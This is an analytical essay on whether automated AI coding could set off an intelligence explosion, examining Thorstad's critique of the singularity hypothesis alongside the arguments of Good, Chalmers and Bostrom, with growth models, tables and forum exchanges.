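# Could automated coding lead to superintelligence? Doubts about the intelligence explosion, and the replies

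## What the intelligence explosion hypothesis says and where coding comes in

The intelligence explosion hypothesis holds that AI systems able to improve AI would set off accelerating progress and soon far surpass humans. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The predicted result is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work, not just in a few fields such as chess or programming. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts these predictions, uses the term "singularity hypothesis" for the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

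The idea is about sixty years old, but the argument for it now usually starts with automated coding. AI companies have models that write most of their software. At Anthropic, models wrote more than 80% of the code that entered the codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. According to the argument, models that write software will take over AI research and build better models, which will do the next round of research even better.

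### Good's argument of 1965

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is mostly about how a brain might work, but it is famous for a few lines that are reproduced on organism.earth's page of Good's quotations. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which still looks like a good guess. He also thought it more likely than not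 that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Most of Good's argument is close to true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines. But an explosion does not "unquestionably" follow, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor designs one that is 5 points better, the next gain is 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the process cannot keep up with the rest.

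The loop in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. People use the phrase loosely, but Anthropic reserves it for the extreme case of a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says that no such system exists yet. The word "self" is also a little misleading. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, more realistically treats the loop as a property of a whole research operation, including its staff, models, chips and testing procedures.

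Other technologies have this kind of feedback too. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips, but nobody expects an explosion from that. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may be different because, as AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the process that produces the next improvement.

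### How companies build a model, and which parts are coding

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs the network on huge amounts of data and gradually adjusts those numbers to improve its answers. People (and now models) write the code used to train and run the network, but not the numbers themselves.

Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it met easy problems before hard ones. Someone first has to choose this idea over many others. The team then writes code to sort the problems by difficulty, changes the software that feeds data to the network, and fixes problems that arise in running the system on many chips at once. Next, it runs experiments, training small models with and without the change and debating whether the difference is real and will hold in a model a thousand times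 larger. If it seems to, the change goes into the training run for the finished model along with many other changes. That run can take three months or more. Finally, the company tests the model's skill and safety and decides whether to release it or go back a step.

Most of the cost of developing AI models comes before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final training runs made up about 12% and 23% of this spending. AI research is therefore mostly trying things out, and it uses a great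 deal of experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than run finished models.

Every stage after the idea involves code. Engineers need it to launch experiments, keep the training run going and score the tests, so a model that codes well can help with nearly every stage. The remaining work is choosing what to try, judging what the results mean, and waiting for the machines to finish. Anthropic divides its work in much the same way, into engineering and research, and reports that Claude, its family of models, still falls well short of people at choosing goals.

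Automation reached coding early because computers can check many pieces of code by running tests, and developers can train models by reinforcing the attempts that pass. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics, but objects that progress on checkable tasks need not bring the other abilities that self-improvement requires. Chan and colleagues agree that ease of checking matters, but are more hopeful about automating AI research. They argue that AI companies may well automate their own jobs before most others, because AI research is digital work with many clear measures of success and the companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

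### Software and hardware routes

AI progress comes from better software and from more and better chips, and a feedback loop could run through either. AI systems could improve algorithms, data and code, or they could help design chips and perhaps, with robots, manufacture them. The software and hardware routes differ mainly in speed. A company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while new chips require factories and data centres that take years to build. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

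Better software could yield far better AI on the same chips, and software has already improved a lot. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly two and a half each year. Companies were also rapidly buying chips during this period, so these gains don't prove that software would have advanced as fast without the added chips.

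Older doubts about the intelligence explosion often concerned whether AI could build better chips quickly enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents software improvement as a way around this doubt. Arguments that start from coding naturally take this route, since coding models produce software. Better models also earn more revenue, which buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already under way inside individual companies. Someone who refuted the software version of the hypothesis would still have to address the slower loops through chip design and revenue.

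### The modern argument in five premises

The modern argument starts with a machine that is good at coding, and it needs further steps to reach the machine I. J. Good started with, which was better than everyone at everything.

1. *AI that codes well will come to do AI research as a whole.* Coding skill has to grow into, or arrive together with, the ability to choose problems and to know which results to trust. The end of this road is full automation of AI research, the point at which AI can do every task in the field without human researchers.

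2. *The added research labour will outrun the growing difficulty of research.* Research labour here means the quantity of thinking work, by humans or AI, adjusted for its quality. The supply could be enormous. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on work that would fill a researcher's day. Dividing one by the other gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. On the other side, fields from agriculture to drug development have needed ever more researchers just to keep up the same rate of progress.

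3. *Fixed computing power will not stop it.* Twenty million automated researchers would still have to share the chips on which they test their ideas. The premise is that they would learn to get by with smaller, cheaper or better-chosen experiments. Forethought points out that better algorithms have made experiments cheaper in the past; Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this question mixed.

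4. *Neither will leftover human tasks or unavoidable delays.* Anthropic has already found that when models write more code, the people who review it become the bottleneck. And a training run that takes three months takes three months, however clever the researchers who are waiting for it.

5. *The result will be general superintelligence, not only better AI researchers.* Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and show that the narrow kind could accelerate alone. An AI agent can test a change to a training program quickly. In biology it may have to wait for cells to grow.

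The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a one in three chance. The outcome also depends on which premise fails. If AI never learns to choose research problems, people will keep directing a very productive research operation, and Anthropic thinks its own evidence points towards this future. If only the step to general ability fails, AI will become extraordinarily good at AI research, and perhaps at mathematics, without a matching leap in medicine or politics.

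### Three kinds of faster progress

"AI is speeding up AI research" can describe at least three different futures, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. The table gives invented figures for each future, showing the AI progress made each year, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
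| Steady faster growth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |

A one-off speed-up happens when AI finds efficiency gains that researchers can make only once. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code is 50% efficient today, it can become at most twice as efficient. AI stays permanently ahead of where it would have been, but the pace of progress drops back.

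With steady faster growth, the pace of progress rises to a new level and stays there. Even this would be dramatic. If algorithms had been getting three times as efficient every year, doubling the pace would make them nine times as efficient every year. A constant pace would probably depend on a continuing supply of new staff and chips, because in the model of Cunningham and colleagues the loop alone sustains one only if its strength happens to exactly offset the growing difficulty of research.

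Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour or computing power. If a company's progress speeds up while it doubles its staff and triples its chips, the added staff and chips may explain the change. A software intelligence explosion requires acceleration that is fast as well as self-sustaining. A pace that rose by 3% a year would take 78 years to reach ten times its starting value. Acceleration could also end after it has begun, since the easy improvements may run out.

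In the second year of the table, steady growth and self-sustaining acceleration look identical, and the one-off speed-up looks better than either. Burtsev formalizes this difficulty with a number, much like an epidemic's reproduction number, that compares how much an improvement helps later research with how fast research gets harder. If the number is above 1, improvements lead to larger improvements, and if it is below 1, their effects die away. A laboratory with plenty of money and talent can progress very fast even with a value below 1. With a value of 1.05, an extra gain of 1 would become 1.05 in the next development cycle, then 1.10, then 1.16, and for some time nobody could tell this from ordinary good progress.

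A sceptic can therefore accept that AI writes nearly all the code, that it has found large savings nobody had noticed, and that AI research will run at twice its old pace for decades, and still deny that the pace will keep rising by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think such a rise is possible in the near future. In September 2026 they judged from rough figures that the loop was still too weak to sustain one, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

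## Thorstad's reasons for doubting the hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, David Thorstad (2024) of Vanderbilt University grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing faster and faster until it far exceeded that of people. Earlier critics had mostly argued that "general intelligence" is too muddled an idea, or that machines would not reach the human level any time soon. Thorstad relies on neither claim, and that choice has aged well because machines can now program.

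He also defended the paper in a three-part series on his blog, Reflective Altruism. Much of the debate about it took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to direct charitable money to where it does the most good. Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* and Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper appeared there, and Thorstad replied to readers in the comments on both.

### What has to grow, and how fast

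Thorstad takes the outline of his definition of a singularity hypothesis from Amnon Eden and colleagues, who edited a 2012 anthology on the subject. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a break in human history.

Thorstad takes the quantity to be the general intelligence of artificial agents, growing through recursive self-improvement, rather than, say, economic output. He doesn't think the hypothesis fails just because "intelligence" is vague. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, he says the philosopher David Chalmers has a good answer to this objection. If machines' scores on a collection of a hundred IQ tests, school exams and AI benchmarks rose at an accelerating rate until they were well beyond the human level,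 it would not be very reassuring to hear that this wasn't really intelligence.

Accelerating growth can mean two things. If a machine goes from 1 unit of intelligence to 2, and then from 2 to 4, the second gain is larger, but both are 100%. This is exponential growth, which accelerates only in the absolute size of the gains. Thorstad points out that it is often too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. Most authors have therefore had hyperbolic growth in mind, in which the percentage itself keeps rising and intelligence would become infinite at a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and would be infinite at 18.

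Thorstad is right that hyperbolic growth is a very strong assumption. Growth can become infinite at a fixed date only if generation time, the time each round of self-improvement takes, rapidly approaches zero. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a fixed date.

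Defenders of the hypothesis imagine a break in history in which machines could copy every living person into digital form, or make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum intelligence for such machines at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

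Growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time to reach superintelligence, and Thorstad uses world population to warn that it may not. The population grew at an exponential or even hyperbolic pace from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extended this trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Near the end of 2026, the population is a little over eight billion.

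One reader of Kruus's summary asked why more than a few days of explosive growth would be necessary, since people would lose control of their future as soon as something smarter came along. Thorstad replied that acceleration which soon stops would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Their disagreement was partly about the word "sustained", which here means lasting through many multiples of human intelligence. In Bostrom's model that takes less than 18 months. But the reader had a point that the break could come earlier, since machines only modestly smarter than people, running in millions of copies, might be enough to cause it. Thorstad took the thousandfold standard from the hypothesis's defenders, which is fair, but refuting a thousandfold leap would not rule out a smaller one.

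### Who has to prove what

Thorstad calls the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it looks unlikely before anyone examines the specific evidence for it. He concludes that its defenders need to give "many excellent reasons" for their growth claims, and that low confidence is appropriate until they do. He does not think it is enough to show that an explosion is physically possible or that nothing rules it out.

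The principle is sound, but how much evidence the hypothesis needs depends on how low its prior probability is. Suppose some evidence is twenty times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. That evidence would raise a prior of one in a thousand to about 2%, and a prior of one in ten to about 69%. Thorstad doesn't give a number, so the dispute depends on how unusual sustained acceleration is.

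Some of his critics think it isn't unusual. A commenter under Kruus's summary cited 2020 work by David Roodman suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run. If so, it is hardly extraordinary to forecast that the pattern will roughly continue. Under Harris's summary, Thorstad called it "deeply misleading" to say that accelerating growth has been the norm. In his view, the economy moved from slower to faster modes of growth, none of which was itself accelerating. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this sounds very much like growth that has accelerated over time.

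Greenblatt has the stronger argument about past growth, since growth rates did rise over the centuries, whether smoothly or in jumps. But he also thinks that population was probably a main driver of that rise. For a long time, more people had more ideas, which helped to feed more people. In the twentieth century, population growth slowed even as people got richer. Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI argues that AI could restart the process, because an economy can turn extra output into extra AI workers. Standard growth models then predict hyperbolic growth even if ideas keep getting harder to find. History therefore gives the hypothesis some support, if AI can replace human workers in most tasks. It gives much less support for the predicted speed, since the earlier acceleration took centuries and Bostrom expects the new one to take months or years at most.

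Another reader, RobertM, complained that it wasn't clear what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of the explosion itself. Thorstad gives a partial answer in the paper, inviting defenders to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and adding that nobody has. Defenders would also have to explain why the growth should continue, which is where the population forecasters of 1960 went wrong. Thorstad thinks Chalmers and Bostrom both fail to do this.

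### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Besides objecting to the strength of the claim, Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are shrewder and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but in the 2000s it yielded less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry sustained the doubling with vastly more labour and money.

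AI systems that do research might avoid part of this problem. Human scientists have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, and Thorstad concedes that machines are good at storing large amounts of knowledge. But once the easier ideas have been found, the remaining ones are harder for any researcher to find, however clever. Even a small decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

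Thorstad doesn't regard this as decisive. He told Sevilla that a defender of the hypothesis can assume stronger growth to make up for the diminishing returns. The chip industry offset diminishing returns in a similar way for four decades by increasing its effort. The examples show that progress takes increasing effort, but not whether AI could supply enough research labour to sustain it.

Bottlenecks are a different problem, because extra effort elsewhere doesn't remove them. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects such obstacles in hardware, which requires mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. He also expects them in software, because researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time and may already be near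 the best achievable performance.

The commenter calebp objected that the ingredients of AI progress can often replace one another. A company that runs short of data can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that need less. How far this works depends on the details of AI research. But even a limit of ten times is generous, since it would allow a decade of progress in a year. The guess about software has also not held up well so far. The computation needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which shows that there was plenty of room for improvement.

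Thorstad's argument from physical limits is easiest to see in chips. Packing more transistors into the same area pushes more energy through it, and a circuit can take only so much before it overheats. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, which makes them hard to manufacture and introduces quantum effects. Thorstad concludes that any route to better AI will eventually run into limits set by resources or the laws of physics. People may find ways around some of these limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look.

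Thorstad is surely right that every route to improvement has a limit, but the width of a transistor is weak evidence of whether that limit is near the human level or far above it. RobertM argues that humans must be close to the stupidest possible beings that could design something smarter than themselves, because our talent for science is a by-product of simpler skills such as using tools and dealing with other people. That would leave a lot of room for greater intelligence. The human brain also runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics evidently allows human-level intelligence on very little power. Neither point shows that progress beyond the human level would be quick.

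The chip examples also matter less for arguments that start from coding. A software intelligence explosion would, by definition, happen on a fixed stock of chips, so the end of Moore's law would mainly slow the hardware route. Software must also have limits, but nobody knows where they are.

### What exponentially more computing power bought

Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows sublinearly with processing speed and memory, meaning that ten times the speed and memory gives less than ten times the intelligence. Speed and memory have grown exponentially for decades. If intelligence grew in proportion to them, it would also grow exponentially as long as the trend continued.

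His main evidence comes from Neil Thompson and colleagues, who in 2022 surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, people had used exponentially more computing power over time, but performance had improved only about linearly. They measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating, a points system that ranks players by their results against one another.

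Thorstad also argues from transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He says that anyone who accepts the figure must define "intelligence" and explain why a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a human would have godlike powers, when a 33-million-fold increase gave computers nothing of the kind. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing capacity, and suggests that hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require even faster growth.

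The argument applies to software as well as chips. Halving the computation an algorithm needs has roughly the same effect as doubling the number of chips. So if doubling the chips adds a fixed number of rating points, halving the computation should add about the same number.

### Linear on which scale?

The obvious reply is that whether progress looks linear depends on the units. Elo ratings, for example, tie differences in rating to ratios of results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. In general, a lead of *D* points gives a ratio of 10^(*D*/400).

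Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a chess program's rating (the figure is invented). The program gains 600 points after ten doublings and 1,200 after twenty, so its rating grows linearly. But it would outscore its original version by about 32 to 1 after ten doublings and by 1,000 to 1 after twenty, so the same progress is exponential when measured by game results.

The same thing happens in Thorstad's transistor example. The table shows how much more intelligent computers became between 1972 and 2022 under three assumptions about how intelligence depends on the number of transistors.

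| Intelligence grows with | Total increase, 1972–2022 | Increase each time transistors double |
|---|---|---|
| The number of transistors | 33 million times | 100% |
| The square root of the number | 5,700 times | 41% |
| The logarithm of the number | 25 equal steps | 1 step |

Thorstad's conclusion that exponential progress needs faster-than-exponential inputs follows if progress grows with the logarithm of inputs, but not from sublinear growth in general. The square root is also sublinear, since quadrupling the transistors only doubles the result. Yet if transistors double every two years, their square root grows by 41% every two years, which is still exponential. The invented chess program behaves like the logarithm if we count rating points and like the square root if we count results.

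A footnote in Thorstad's paper makes the gap more important. It discusses scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers add parameters, data and computation. These laws are power laws, as is the square root function. Thorstad rightly stresses that they fall short of the proportionality Chalmers needs, but a power law still turns exponential growth in the input into exponential improvement in the output, at a lower rate.

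None of this saves the hypothesis, because the choice of units is just as much a problem for its defenders. Almost any steady progress can look explosive on a stretched scale, so "a thousand times more intelligent than a human" means little until someone names the scale and explains why it matters, as Thorstad demands. He expects critics to object that measures such as chess ratings are imperfect measures of intelligence, and invites them to supply better ones. To the suggestion that gains look linear because each step is harder than the last, he replies that this would only move the problem elsewhere.

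For self-improvement, the measure that matters is how quickly AI can find the next improvement. A model that scores 5 points higher on an exam than its predecessor has doubled by this measure if it finds improvements twice as fast, and hasn't improved at all if it finds them no faster, however the exam is scored. Data on chess and oil reservoirs don't measure this. Weather prediction may be especially misleading, because small errors in a forecast grow exponentially, so each extra day of accurate forecasting requires a large increase in precision. Linear gains there may be better evidence about the weather than about intelligence. Thorstad's evidence is a good reason not to assume that more computing power automatically brings proportionally more intelligence, but a weak reason to think self-improvement will fizzle out.

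### From "scientifically implausible" to "undersupported"

*Against the singularity hypothesis* first appeared in November 2022 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, where Thorstad then worked. In the abstract on the institute's website, Thorstad says that the hypothesis rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions". The abstract in the working paper itself calls these assumptions just "implausible", and the version in *Philosophical Studies* calls them "undersupported". The *Philosophical Studies* version also recommends "low credence" in the hypothesis until better evidence arrives, rather than "very low credence", and describes the assumption that self-improving AI could overcome every major bottleneck as "strong" rather than "implausible".

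An undersupported assumption, unlike an implausible one, may well be true, so the published wording leaves room for a better argument or new data to make the hypothesis credible. The verdict also depends on which arguments Thorstad examined, chiefly those of Chalmers and Bostrom. A reader could agree that both fail and still think a newer argument succeeds.

This need not mean that Thorstad became less sceptical. In the published paper he still gives his opinion that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, though he now adds that others may disagree. In later comments on the forum, he said he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because the arguments there don't justify a particular number and referees would make him remove it. When he calls arguments inconclusive, he wants readers to decide for themselves how badly they fail. "Undersupported" is still the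 better word for what the paper establishes, because its examples from drugs, crops and chips show that progress often slows, which is far from showing that AI research will slow before it produces superintelligence.

### What Thorstad has said since, and what has changed

In the podcast interview, Thorstad described two common responses to his paper. Some people say that there are now better reasons to worry about AI, with better data behind them, that don't depend on an intelligence explosion. He has some sympathy with this response. Others defend what he calls the weak singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI will improve and reach human level, but not necessarily at an accelerating rate or go orders of magnitude further. He has no patience with this response. People are free to make that claim, he says, but it is a different one and needs its own discussion. He accepts that some researchers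 have built models in which an explosion occurs, and mentions Epoch AI and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, but says critics have more often given him the other two responses.

His exchange with Sevilla was about the same distinction. Sevilla had argued that even cautious models allow economic growth up to ten times faster than that of today's leading economies. Thorstad replied that this would be accelerated growth, a jump to a higher rate, and not accelerating growth, in which the rate keeps rising. He is right about the distinction, but the jump could matter enormously. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, suggested using "singularity" for a more than tenfold increase in the size of the economy within a decade. Steady growth of about 26% a year would multiply the economy by ten in a decade, with no acceleration after the initial jump. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*,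 MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something comparable in technology, even without a software feedback loop, such as a hundred years of advances in ten once AI can take over a good part of researchers' work. Thorstad's paper does little to make that prospect less likely, and he never claimed that it did.

He declined to make forecasts in the interview. Sceptics had embarrassed themselves too, he said, by announcing that AI would never do something that it did six months later. He criticised *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, more strongly, saying that its arguments failed when he examined them closely. He would like its authors, and others who expect an explosion, to write rigorous papers that he could answer.

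The progress of 2025 and 2026 doesn't affect much of Thorstad's argument, because he had already granted that machines might approach human intelligence. He can accept that models write most of Anthropic's code. He would find it much harder to explain progress that kept speeding up without matching growth in staff and chips, but Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback was still too weak to sustain such acceleration.

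However, Thorstad's burden-of-proof argument is somewhat weaker now than in 2022, when a machine that helped to build its successor was largely hypothetical and a very low prior was easy to defend. AI now does a good part of the work of building AI, so someone who expects the feedback to strengthen is extrapolating from an existing process. That should raise the prior, so less evidence is needed to make the hypothesis credible. Its proponents still need evidence that the acceleration would last, since the population forecasters of 1960 were also extrapolating from an existing process.

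## Whether Chalmers and Bostrom supply the missing evidence

The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have both argued in detail that self-improving machines would become far more intelligent than humans. Chalmers reasons from one generation of machines to the next, and Bostrom gives an equation for the rate of improvement. Thorstad examines both arguments and finds too little evidence in either. He is mostly right, though some of his objections prove less than he thinks.

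### From human-level AI to far beyond it

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises that there will be AI++:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
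2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", which are disasters, shortages of resources, or decisions not to build the next machine. He thought such decisions were the most likely to stop the process. In 2010 he also said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

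For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people could eventually copy in software, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Premise 2 depends on whether people build AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that is easy to improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving doesn't make the children more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and AI companies now do both.

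The explosion comes in premise 3. If people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than they are, it can design a machine that people could not have designed, which is more intelligent again by at least the same proportion. That machine designs another, and enough rounds lead to AI++. I. J. Good's argument worked the same way but left open whether the gains might shrink. Chalmers rules that out by assuming that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the best machine it can design is 10% more intelligent than the best its maker could design.

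If every round brings a gain of 10%, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 rounds. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the increase never exceeds about 21%. With a slower decline, where each gain is 2% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.8%, 9.6%), intelligence still grows a hundredfold, in about 145 rounds. If each gain is 5% smaller, intelligence never grows more than about sevenfold.

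Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article and repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, but nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. Anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different from training teachers.

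### The evidence from Alan Turing

Chalmers offers one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small, but it enabled Turing to design a computer while the average human designed "nothing of importance".

Thorstad objects that this evidence describes only a single moment, and a favourable one, because in the early days of computing nobody had yet used up the easy ideas. He is willing to grant that proportionality held then, but he doubts that it would continue through a long process of self-improvement.

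The objection succeeds against the Turing example, but Chalmers points out that the thesis need only hold for some type of AI system and for a limited number of rounds, perhaps a hundred. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), makes the same point in his defence. The thesis doesn't have to hold exactly either, since gains that shrink by 2% a round are enough. Still, 49 rounds is a long way to extrapolate from one man's work on the first computers.

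Bales and colleagues add that the gains could come indirectly and slowly. A more intelligent system might merely give human engineers ideas that take years of trial and error to turn into improvements. This makes the thesis easier to believe but less useful. If each round took two years, 49 rounds would take 98 years, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Chalmers expects the later rounds to go faster because the machines will run on much faster hardware than the brain, but that is a separate assumption.

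Thorstad's other objection is that skill at design is not the same as intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines. Chalmers can answer this, because he shows that the argument works for any ability that amplifies itself, and he suggests programming ability as an example. Thorstad replies that the Turing example then fails, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing may well have been enormously better at design than an average person. That seems right, and it means the Turing example provides no evidence for the proportionality thesis.

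The distinction between design and intelligence is much less of a problem for an argument that starts from coding, because that argument can begin with the ability to improve AI systems and leave out "intelligence".

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Someone with Turing's brain in 1500 would not have designed a computer. The ability to design AI could therefore grow through better tools and accumulated results, even if no single model became much more intelligent. It could also stall when the tools stopped improving.

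The drawback of leaving intelligence out is that an explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of the world only if other abilities rose with it. Chalmers says it is an open question how far they would.

Bales and colleagues also ask whether the thesis is well defined. One object can weigh 10% more than another, but intelligence may allow only rankings, like finishing positions in a race, for which "10% more" has no meaning. Chalmers concedes that his argument almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Measuring design ability by how quickly a system finds improvements would avoid the ranking problem, because one speed can be 10% higher than another.

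In his reply, Chalmers acknowledged that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. He said that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that none of the commentators had focused on it. As a fallback, he suggested that speed and numbers might accomplish much of what intelligence does. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Doing even one genius's share in that time would require a speed-up of about 160 million times.

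### Effort divided by resistance

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposes that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

*dI/dt* = *O*/*R*

Optimization power (*O*) is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance (*R*) is the effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence (*I*) by one unit.

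Bostrom expects effort to increase as AI attracts more money and researchers, and to increase faster after the "crossover", the point at which the system itself supplies most of the effort. He argues that from then on, the effort going into improving the system (*O*) is proportional to the system's capability (*I*), so *O* = *aI*, where *a* is a constant.

If recalcitrance stays at a constant value *k*, the equation becomes *dI/dt* = (*a*/*k*)*I*. Intelligence then grows by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, so that *R* = 1/*I*, the equation becomes *dI/dt* = *aI*². Starting from an intelligence of *I*₀, the solution is

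*I* = *I*₀ / (1 − *aI*₀*t*)

The bottom of this fraction reaches zero when *t* = 1/(*aI*₀), and intelligence becomes infinite at that moment.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2017) adds the case in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The extra effort and the extra recalcitrance then cancel out, so intelligence grows only linearly. The table shows how much difference this makes if the first doubling takes a year in every case.

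| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 6 months | 3 months | Just under 2 years |
| Stays constant | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| Rises in proportion | 2 years | 4 years | 1,023 years |

In the case where recalcitrance falls, Bostrom predicts that the system's intelligence would double in 7.5 months and become infinite after 18 months. This assumes that human effort alone would double the system's intelligence in 18 months, and that the system starts by contributing as much effort as the humans do.

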